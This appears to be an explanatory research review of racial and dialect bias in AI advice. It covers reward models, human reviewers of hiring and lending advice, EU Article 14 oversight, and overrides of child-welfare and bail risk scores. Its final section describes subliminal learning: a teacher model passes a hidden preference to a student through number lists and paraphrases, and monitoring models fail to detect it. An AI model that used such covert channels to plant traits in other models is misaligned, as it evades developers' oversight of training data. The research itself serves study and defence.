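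When the models rated each tweet separately, they still favoured standard English on almost every trait, though the effects were mostly small to medium. The gap was largest for traits closely tied to language, such as "articulation" (0.59 to 0.69), and was below 0.2 for "determination". A low rating for articulation may partly reflect how formal a tweet is, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice than a low rating for intelligence. When the models rated both versions side by side, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently.

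Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 when they compared tweets side by side. Bui and colleagues also found that models were more biased when told that someone spoke a dialect than when they only saw text written in it. Hofmann and colleagues had named a race instead of a dialect, which may explain why they found the apparent opposite, that overt associations were more positive than covert ones. Feedback training may have taught models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the word "Bavarian".

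Most of this research on African American English relies on the same 2,019 translated tweets. If the crowd workers who translated them also made them politer or clearer, every study that uses them would overstate the bias.

### Bias in the reward model

In the career advice example, the reward was the same for both dialects, which isn't true of real reward models. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and then on the same prompts and answers converted by a program into African American English. All 17 scored the preferred answer higher less often in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number when asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but reversed that ranking when the question was "What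 my partner iPhone PIN?"

Every reward model also scored the standard English version of an answer above the version converted to African American English. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English, and two showed no significant difference. The strong preference in the first test may therefore be partly due to the stiffness of the converted text. The second test also had a weakness, because its texts were not answers to any prompt.

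### Supplying the missing comparison

According to Hofmann and colleagues, common sets of ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Adding text in African American English does not fill that gap. Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 rated conversations into the dialect and trained Llama 3 on them, but the covert pattern persisted. The translations may have been poor. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a version of Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people do, although the study did not test GPT-3.5. Even with perfect translations, each rater's choice would still have involved only one dialect.

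Mire and colleagues note that raters are often unrepresentative of a model's users and that people who don't speak African American English often hear it as rude. Raters who speak the dialect could correct such misreadings and might make reward models more accurate on it, but they still couldn't see that a model had given someone else a better answer. Written principles, such as a rule to judge people alike whatever their dialect, have the same limit if the person or model applying them reads one conversation at a time.

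Kondapally and colleagues added the missing comparison between two speakers who say the same thing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the effect size fell for about half of the traits and rose for others, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones improved. When the model rated tweets side by side, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight. An anti-bias instruction sometimes worked better, but its results varied more between runs.

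Some of the increases may come from how effect size is calculated, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that the standard English version of a tweet scores one point higher in 30% of pairs and one point lower in 10%. The average gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the effect size is 0.33. If training leaves a one-point gap in favour of standard English in 12% of pairs and no gap in the rest, the effect size rises to 0.37, even though the share of pairs scored differently has fallen from 40% to 12%. Training on matched pairs may therefore have worked better than these results suggest, at least for ratings of single tweets.

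Matched pairs also require a difference that someone can write down. As Barnhart and colleagues point out, many groups have no dialect that shows up so clearly in text, so developers would need another way to build pairs for them.

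## People reviewing biased hiring and lending advice

Human review takes place after a language model has given its advice, unlike the ratings in human feedback training, which influence the model before anyone uses it. Most employers that screen applicants with AI seem to rely on human review. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, a different team from the auditors of pymetrics), cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it.

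Human reviewers can take account of circumstances that the data doesn't record. Review also makes someone accountable, because a rejected applicant can ask a person for reasons and dispute them. And a reviewer with the power to overrule can stop a bad recommendation from becoming a decision. To correct bias, review depends on the power to overrule, which is useful only if the reviewer notices biased advice and is free to reject it. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reviewers need the information to evaluate a system's output and the authority to override it without fear of repercussions.

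### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human review into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to supply these systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
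- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

A second reviewer is required only for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers, the companies that supply the systems, have the duty to enable awareness of automation bias. An employer's deadlines and workload also affect how carefully its staff check advice, and providers have little control over those.

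Article 14 does not yet apply to hiring systems. According to the National Law Review, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment published in July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the same date. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

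The amendment also relaxed a related duty. Employers originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Choosing three candidates out of five

Wilson and colleagues tested whether reviewers would correct racially biased advice. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and showed them lists of five male candidates for a job. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had CVs of similar quality, written by ChatGPT and checked by human raters, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read each list and choose three people to interview.

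Each participant worked through four lists. The first came without advice. The other three, in random order, came with recommendations that the participants believed were an AI system's but that the researchers had set themselves:

- Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate.
- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one side about as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a simulated screening.

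Half of the jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each participant, the biased advice either followed the stereotype that links white people with high status or went against it. The real models had favoured white candidates for low-status jobs too, so "moderate" advice copied from them didn't always fit the stereotype. The table therefore shows which candidates the advice favoured. Everyone chose three people, so each valid answer had a majority from one group. The figures for people's choices are the estimated chances that this majority was white.

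| | High-status jobs: advice favouring white candidates | High-status jobs: white majority chosen | Low-status jobs: advice favouring white candidates | Low-status jobs: white majority chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral advice | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
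| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they followed it up to about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured.

Reviewers resisted severe bias a little, though it still did more damage overall, and they passed on the realistic, moderate bias almost in full. For high-status jobs, reversing the direction of the severe bias moved the advice by 100 percentage points and people's choices by 81. Reversing the moderate bias moved the advice by 47 points and choices by 50.

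The close match under moderate bias is less exact than it looks. The researchers discarded many of these lists because of an error in the recommendation rates, which left 1,526 usable lists from 528 people. By a rough count, each figure for moderate bias is based on 70 lists and could be off by ten points. After correction for multiple tests, all the comparisons for severe bias were statistically significant, but three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and no or neutral advice were not.

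The advice was also easy to follow because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use it to break the tie without choosing a noticeably worse candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. But it does resemble the situation where subtle bias matters most, when several applicants are reasonable choices and a small preference can determine which one is chosen.

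### Taking a bias test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test about race and social status before seeing the CVs, and the other half took it afterwards. Many employers use such tests in training to make staff aware of their own associations.

Taking the test first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. For high-status jobs, people chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where people chose the Asian candidates less often.

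The University of Washington's summary, that "bias dropped 13%", makes the evidence for training look stronger than it is. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual differences behind the 13% was significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not report that the effect depended on the advice, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them less likely to copy a biased recommendation. It may also simply have revealed that the study was about race, which the researchers had tried to hide. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their decisions.

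### Dismissing the advice and following it anyway

After the task, participants rated the quality of the advice and its importance to their decisions. Those who rated it highly tended to make more biased choices, but rating it poorly gave little protection. When the advice was severely biased towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called it poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a white majority than with no advice.

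People who rated the advice as unimportant were more selective about which advice they followed. Severely biased advice changed their choices by only 4% on average when it fitted the stereotype, but by 49% when it went against it. The researchers suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. If so, reviewers would be least prepared for the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found in recent models, which favoured Black candidates and women. But the analysis was exploratory, and people rated the advice after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings.

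### Professionals who knew how the advice worked

Online participants may be less careful than people who hire for a living. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, people chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 trials, and the researchers excluded those trials. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

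The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid each professional according to the sums completed or the money repaid by one of the applicants they had chosen.

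One group of professionals worked without advice. A second received grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A third received grades from a "fair" model without those two features. The researchers had first tried software that corrects for bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they deleted both columns. The fair model still used age, education, income and an interview score, any of which could be a proxy for gender or nationality.

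The researchers told the professionals which model their advice came from, and that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate but relying on the fair one would not. The screen also broke each grade down by feature, so a user of the generic model might see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female".

This openness made no difference to how much people followed the advice. Even when either model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They also rated the two models as equally fair. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that people's reported reliance on the advice was unrelated to how much they had followed it.

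Ignoring the advice cost them money. Without advice, the professionals chose no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results:

| | Average result of the people they chose | Average result if they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, generic model | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Hiring, fair model | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Lending, generic model | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
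| Lending, fair model | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |

The benefit of following the models is probably overstated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and set nobody aside for a final test. Still, the professionals would have earned more by following the generic model's advice than the fair model's. The pay scheme gave them a reason to accept discriminatory advice and no reward for being fair.

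### What the advice changed

People followed the advice only weakly, but it still affected the outcomes for men and women. Without advice, the professionals favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair model. The conference paper reports that the generic model led them to favour men instead, while the full report describes only an overall reduction in the bias against men, and a reversal among male professionals.

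The generic model made people less likely to choose Italians, while the fair model had little effect on choices by nationality. German professionals favoured German applicants without advice and still did with the fair model. That model gave no grade for nationality, so it neither encouraged nor corrected the preference.

The professionals had also stated their preferences before they started. The more strongly they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this link was about equally strong whether they received no advice, fair advice or generic advice. This counts against the worry that prejudiced reviewers could use a fair model's accurate baseline to discriminate more precisely. But fair advice also did not stop people from acting on their preferences.

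Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it agreed with them, but the evidence is mixed. Male professionals shifted further towards men than female professionals did. But the model's preference for Germans changed the choices of Italian professionals more than those of German professionals.

The difference between a choice rate of 55% and one of 50% is as large as the gap in the hiring example at the start, which takes more than 3,100 decisions to detect reliably. It looks harmless in any one pair, but even weak reliance on a biased model can produce a subtle bias in the combined decisions.

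### Why reviewers fail

Reviewers can fail to correct biased advice because they can't see the pattern in single cases, because they trust the advice, or because they share its bias. These failures need different remedies, and the two experiments give evidence about different failures.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues mainly isolates the effect of trust in the advice. Shared bias can't explain the results, because participants as a group chose evenly without advice and followed the advice in either direction. "Trust" may be too strong a word in some cases, since people who called the advice poor also followed it, perhaps to save effort or break a tie.

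The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest to isolating shared bias. The professionals had been told about the pattern in advance and could see it in the grades. They followed the advice too weakly for trust in it to explain much, and their own preferences still influenced whom they chose. Telling reviewers that a model discriminates doesn't help much if they don't object to the result. The 13 professionals interviewed afterward generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

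Neither experiment compared reviewers who could see the pattern with reviewers who couldn't, so neither isolates the effect of the pattern being hard to see. But it was hard to see in the lists of five candidates. Each participant saw only one list with severely biased advice. An unbiased system that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would choose both white ones one time in six, so even that list was weak evidence of bias, and one list with moderately biased advice was weaker evidence still.

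An earlier experiment suggests that people can reject advice when its mistakes show up in individual cases. For Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to a given profession, such as surgeon or teacher. Averaged over six professions, the share they identified correctly was:

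| | Model alone | People with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 58% |
| Random advice | 50% | 57% |
| Deep neural network | 85% | 66% |
| Simpler model that counts words | 83% | 72% |

Random advice hardly affected people's accuracy, probably because a biography often shows that a recommendation is wrong, although their own accuracy was also too low to fall far. When two applicants are equally good, their biographies can't show that a biased choice between them is wrong.

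People also followed the word-counting model more closely than the neural network, although the two were about equally accurate and the screen looked the same. Some combinations of person and model made less biased decisions than others, which the researchers link to people following the model less closely. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers will either reduce a model's bias or copy it. It has to measure the bias in the decisions its own reviewers make with its own model.

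### How far the results apply to real hiring

People relied on the advice to very different degrees in the two main experiments. The professionals had just listed their own preferences, earned money for good choices, and saw applicants who differed in obvious ways. The online participants saw candidates of equal quality and were not paid for good choices. Any of these differences could have changed how closely people followed the advice, so neither 90% nor 55% is a good estimate for a real employer.

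Both tasks were also short and artificial. Reviewers saw only four lists or 12 pairs, which gave them little chance to learn a system's patterns. Months of routine use could make reviewers either more alert or less careful. In one experiment, the advice was simulated and all the candidates were men. In the other, the models were real, but the job was adding up numbers. No one's career depended on the decisions, and no reviewer had to justify one to an applicant or a manager.

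### Explanations and training

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice reduces misplaced trust in it. In their review of earlier research, Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. Explanations seem to help more when the task is difficult. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a breakdown of every grade and still followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. Everyone who received advice also received the breakdown, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the explanations had.

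An explanation also has to reveal the bias to be useful, as a breakdown that marks "female" with two minuses does. The language models' written reasons in the hiring tests never mentioned race or gender, so they might have made a reviewer more confident in a biased recommendation.

Training could help reviewers recognise bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on advice when they noticed that it was biased. They recommend teaching people about unfamiliar biases as well as common stereotypes. But even trained reviewers can't see a five-point gap in files they read one at a time. General experience doesn't seem to be enough either, since neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI helped to predict how participants responded to the advice.

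### Showing reviewers their totals

A reviewer who can't see a pattern in single cases might see it in a summary of many. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's account of its study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, giving them clear guidance on when to override the AI's advice, and continuously monitoring the outcomes. The professionals in the study had asked for guidance and feedback. These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

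One reviewer's totals would reveal only a large bias. If a reviewer accepts 50% of men and 30% of equally qualified women, an employer would need about 93 decisions on each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For the same chance of detecting a five-point gap, the employer would need more than six years of records from a reviewer who makes 500 decisions a year. The employer could combine the records of many reviewers, but then one person's bias against women could cancel out another's bias against men, just as opposite gaps in two jobs can.

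The employer would also need to know each applicant's group. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which makes this kind of check difficult. An exception for detecting and correcting bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the July 2026 amendment extends it to the organisations that use them. The exception applies only where the data are strictly necessary, and with strict safeguards.

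### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers could also record their own choice before the system shows its recommendation, but neither experiment tested this. The online participants judged their first list without advice, but the later lists were for different candidates. The professionals stated general preferences beforehand, not a choice between two particular applicants.

Requiring reviewers to form an opinion without the AI's help is meant to address their trust in its advice. It would do nothing about biases they already have. It also takes away much of the time saved by using AI, because someone has to read every application properly.

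Recording reviewers' choices before and after they see the advice would also show how much it changes their decisions. Suppose that the advice leads reviewers to switch from a woman to a man in 8% of cases and from a man to a woman in 3%. It has then moved the balance five percentage points towards men. As with a paired test, a few hundred cases (here about 340) would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift, but the comparison would not reveal a bias present in both choices.

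This works only if the reviewer's first choice is independent of the AI, which may be hard to arrange. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI tools were helping to define job requirements, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates had said. Many recruiters also felt pressure to use the tools, and the researchers warn that relying on them may erode the skills needed to check their output, especially among junior staff.

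These accounts come from a small group chosen because they used such tools, so they don't show how often the tools introduced bias. But they illustrate that advice can reach a reviewer in forms that don't look like a recommendation. If an AI summary leaves out a candidate's strongest answer, a recruiter who reads only the summary has no recommendation to overrule. To make an independent first choice, the recruiter would have to read the original application or listen to the interview.

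## People overriding risk scores in child welfare and bail

Researchers have used child welfare and bail records to compare risk scores with the decisions staff and judges made after seeing them. The findings on racial disparities are mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than if they had followed the score alone. In Kentucky, judges were free to ignore a lenient recommendation, and a gap emerged between Black and white defendants where there had been almost none.

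### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, staff decide whether to investigate the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool that helps them decide, which the county used from August 2016 until late 2018. It had two models, both based on county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public assistance. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if staff did investigate.

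Each model scored every child from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the report had received from either model. Scores of 15 or more counted as high risk and scores below 10 as low.

Before running the tool, a caseworker gathered information about the family and recommended whether to investigate. A supervisor saw the report and the score and made the final decision. Both could disagree with the score. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", but staff could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

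### A fault that produced wrong scores

For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to the tool to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown on screen. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which staff had a free choice.

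Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but the share investigated among cases that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

However, staff did not follow wrong scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations led the county to offer services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that staff had judged well. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the most serious cases as often as usual.

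Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label by mistake. Below the highest scores, staff showed little sign of recognising overestimates.

Some of their apparent skill may come from recalculating the scores with later records. If an investigation led staff to name a different adult as the perpetrator, that change could raise the corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the database fault.

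### Racial gaps with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, while the staff's decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

County employees then told the researchers that they should have used different data, partly because the codes identifying each child contained errors. They supplied new records, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the analysis:

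| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Automatic policy | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held, but the gap was almost as small before staff had the tool (first row). Staff therefore avoided the much larger disparity that the automatic policy would have created, rather than greatly reducing an existing one.

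A smaller gap doesn't prove that the overrides were well judged either. If staff had followed the automatic policy for 40% of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would have been 40% of 17.9, or 7.2 points, almost exactly what the staff achieved. The best evidence that they did better than chance is their response to the faulty scores, although that evidence is about wrong data, not race.

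The accuracy figures don't settle the matter. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%, measured against the outcomes the tool predicts. With the new data, the score was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%, and the researchers no longer drew a conclusion about which was more accurate.

Staff were also trying to do something different from the tool. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed them, and found that they weighed everything they knew about a report and allowed for the score's limitations. They disagreed with the score for reasons that concerned the whole case, and together their decisions narrowed the racial gap. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging the staff by the tool's predictions to rating players at a game they aren't playing.

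### What the automatic policy leaves out

The comparison applies one rule to the same reports, and the result depends on the cut-off. Investigating only the "mandatory" cases would have produced a gap of 11.7 points, and investigating every score of 10 or more would have produced a gap of 13.9 points, both still larger than the staff's gap.

The automatic policy would also have required about a quarter more investigations of Black and white children than staff carried out. The screen showed the highest of several scores, so 58% of children had a score of 15 or more, even though those six steps should cover about 30% of individual scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the county already investigated as many cases as it could, so a real automatic system would probably have used a stricter rule.

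The comparison also cannot show which gap would have been fair. If Black children in the data were more often in danger, some difference would be justified. But reports and foster placements measure danger imperfectly, because they also depend on whom people report and what officials decide. This is the problem of label bias that Amsterdam faced.

The county's leaders have said that the tool never makes decisions by itself, so the automatic policy is not one they proposed. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, later versions of the tool predict only removal from the home, because a high predicted risk of a new report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The second version also stopped using public assistance records. The 17.9-point gap may therefore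 not apply to the current tool, which the department still presents as in use on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

### A lenient recommendation in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the charge. The judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. Totals up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and officers told the judge only the level.

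In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. Before the law, judges had been granting such release to only about a third of defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Many did. If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (This counts everyone who left jail before trial, including people who posted money.)

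Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the law's effect on money bail in about 142,000 cases. High-risk defendants served as a control group because the law made no recommendation for them. Albright subtracted the change for them from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants to remove any trend that affected both groups. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. When all defendants were analyzed together, the difference between the white and Black increases was 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15.

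Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the recommendation was the same for both.

### Even-handed judges and an uneven result

Most of the racial gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of all races. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 4.1 points less on average. When Albright's analysis allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Some judges may also have trusted the recommendation for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones.

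Suppose Judge A sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and Judge B sees 600 white and 400 Black defendants. After the law, the share released without money bail rises by 20 percentage points for each group under Judge A and by 5 points for each group under Judge B. An audit of either judge alone would find no racial disparity in the increase, but across the two courts the share rises by 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 points for Black defendants.

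Albright suggests that the recommendation protected elected judges from political blame if someone they released committed a crime, and that judges in racially mixed places expected less protection. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. After controlling for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant.

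The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which they had apparently considered in only about 80% of cases before. That requirement could explain part of the racial difference. Albright (2025), a later version of the same paper, tries to separate the two effects for defendants as a whole but leaves the results on race out of its main text. The racial result is plausible but less certain than the finding that the recommendation changed decisions.

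### When overrides narrow or widen a gap

Allegheny and Kentucky look less contradictory when their racial gaps are side by side. The table shows how much more often Allegheny staff investigated Black children than white ones, and how much less often Kentucky judges released Black defendants without money bail than white ones.

| Gap in percentage points | Allegheny | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool or recommendation | 7.8 | 1.4 |
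| If people had always followed it | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Actual decisions afterwards | 7.1 | 9.3 |

If people follow a recommendation equally often for both groups and otherwise decide as before, the new gap should fall between the first two rows. In Kentucky it was far larger than either. The recommendation treated the two groups fairly evenly, and the harm came from judges following it more often for one group than the other. In Allegheny the automatic policy treated the groups very unevenly, so the gap stayed small because staff ignored much of it.

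The effect on racial gaps also depends on what the tool advises. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the child welfare tool arrived, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose slightly more for white children than for Black children, which helped to limit the racial gap in investigations. Judges in Kentucky also responded more to the advice when defendants were white, but there following it meant release, so the racial gap widened.

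Following a risk score more closely can also reduce disparities between groups. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children were smaller when workers had access to a risk score. It attributes this to workers comparing a Black child with other low-risk children, and relying less on stereotypes, when they saw a low score. It found no similar disparities by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

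The benefit may not reach every group. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted risk scores, officials confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children, an increase that an audit of race alone would have missed.

### Information, time, experience and feedback

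De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information helped Allegheny's staff most. The staff knew what the caller had said and could open the records behind the score, which still held the correct values for the faulty inputs. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, depended on a short phone call.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without a risk score. Teams that saw scores paid attention to very high and very low ones but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's past and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

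When staff decide independently of the risk score, they can protect families from a bad score, but a good score can also correct fewer of their mistakes. Their independence isn't evidence that the additional information they had made their decisions fairer, since people can also use context to justify a prejudice.

Time pressure is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two places. Earlier research links it to excessive trust in automated advice, but Kentucky's judges often rejected the advice. More time might have helped them judge individual cases, though it would not necessarily have made judges in different counties respond to the advice in the same way.

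*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer staff on a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the risk score than senior colleagues who had worked without one. The hotline could therefore get worse at catching faulty scores as those colleagues leave. The study found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race, so experience may protect against faulty scores without narrowing racial gaps.

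Judges get one-sided feedback on bail decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that a judge can see a mistake when a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. In child welfare, an investigation can at least reveal that a family needed no services. The Allegheny studies don't report whether the staff who took the calls learned from these results.

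None of these studies varied information, time, experience and feedback separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The size of the error probably matters too. A score that is one point too high looks normal, whereas one that is 12 points too low can conflict with the rest of a family's file. In the Allegheny data, about 22% of Black children had scores in the five-point medium range. If they were spread evenly across that range, overestimating every Black child's score by one point would move about 4% of all Black children, or some 750, from medium to high risk. How staff handled the faulty scores gives no reason to think they would notice an error this small.

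## A preference passed on through number sequences

The biases in the earlier cases left some trace in the data, such as an address, a college or a dialect. Even when the signs of race were spread across a chest X-ray, a classifier could find them. Subliminal learning is an extreme case of distributed bias, in which one language model passes a preference to another through training data that has no visible connection to the preference.

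Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, because this is a cheap way to give a smaller model much of a larger one's ability. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025 that the student can pick up more than the developers intended. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They told the teacher in its prompt that it loved an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, with answers such as "412, 533, 654".
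3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They trained the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and then asked it to name its favourite animal.

The filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). The student still chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*). Computer code and worked solutions to maths problems also passed on preferences.

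Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences while its prompt said that it loved a certain animal, and trained a copy of the model on the results. To separate the teacher's preference from any effect of the training itself, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a teacher without a preference. The table shows how much more often the first student chose the animal than the second did:

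| Teacher's favourite | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

A student could therefore develop a preference for dolphins by training on sentences that described them as vicious bullies. Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain this, because the same sentences from the neutral teacher had no significant effect.

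### What readers and classifiers found

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the number lists. They also put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference without being trained on them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither method identified the preference.

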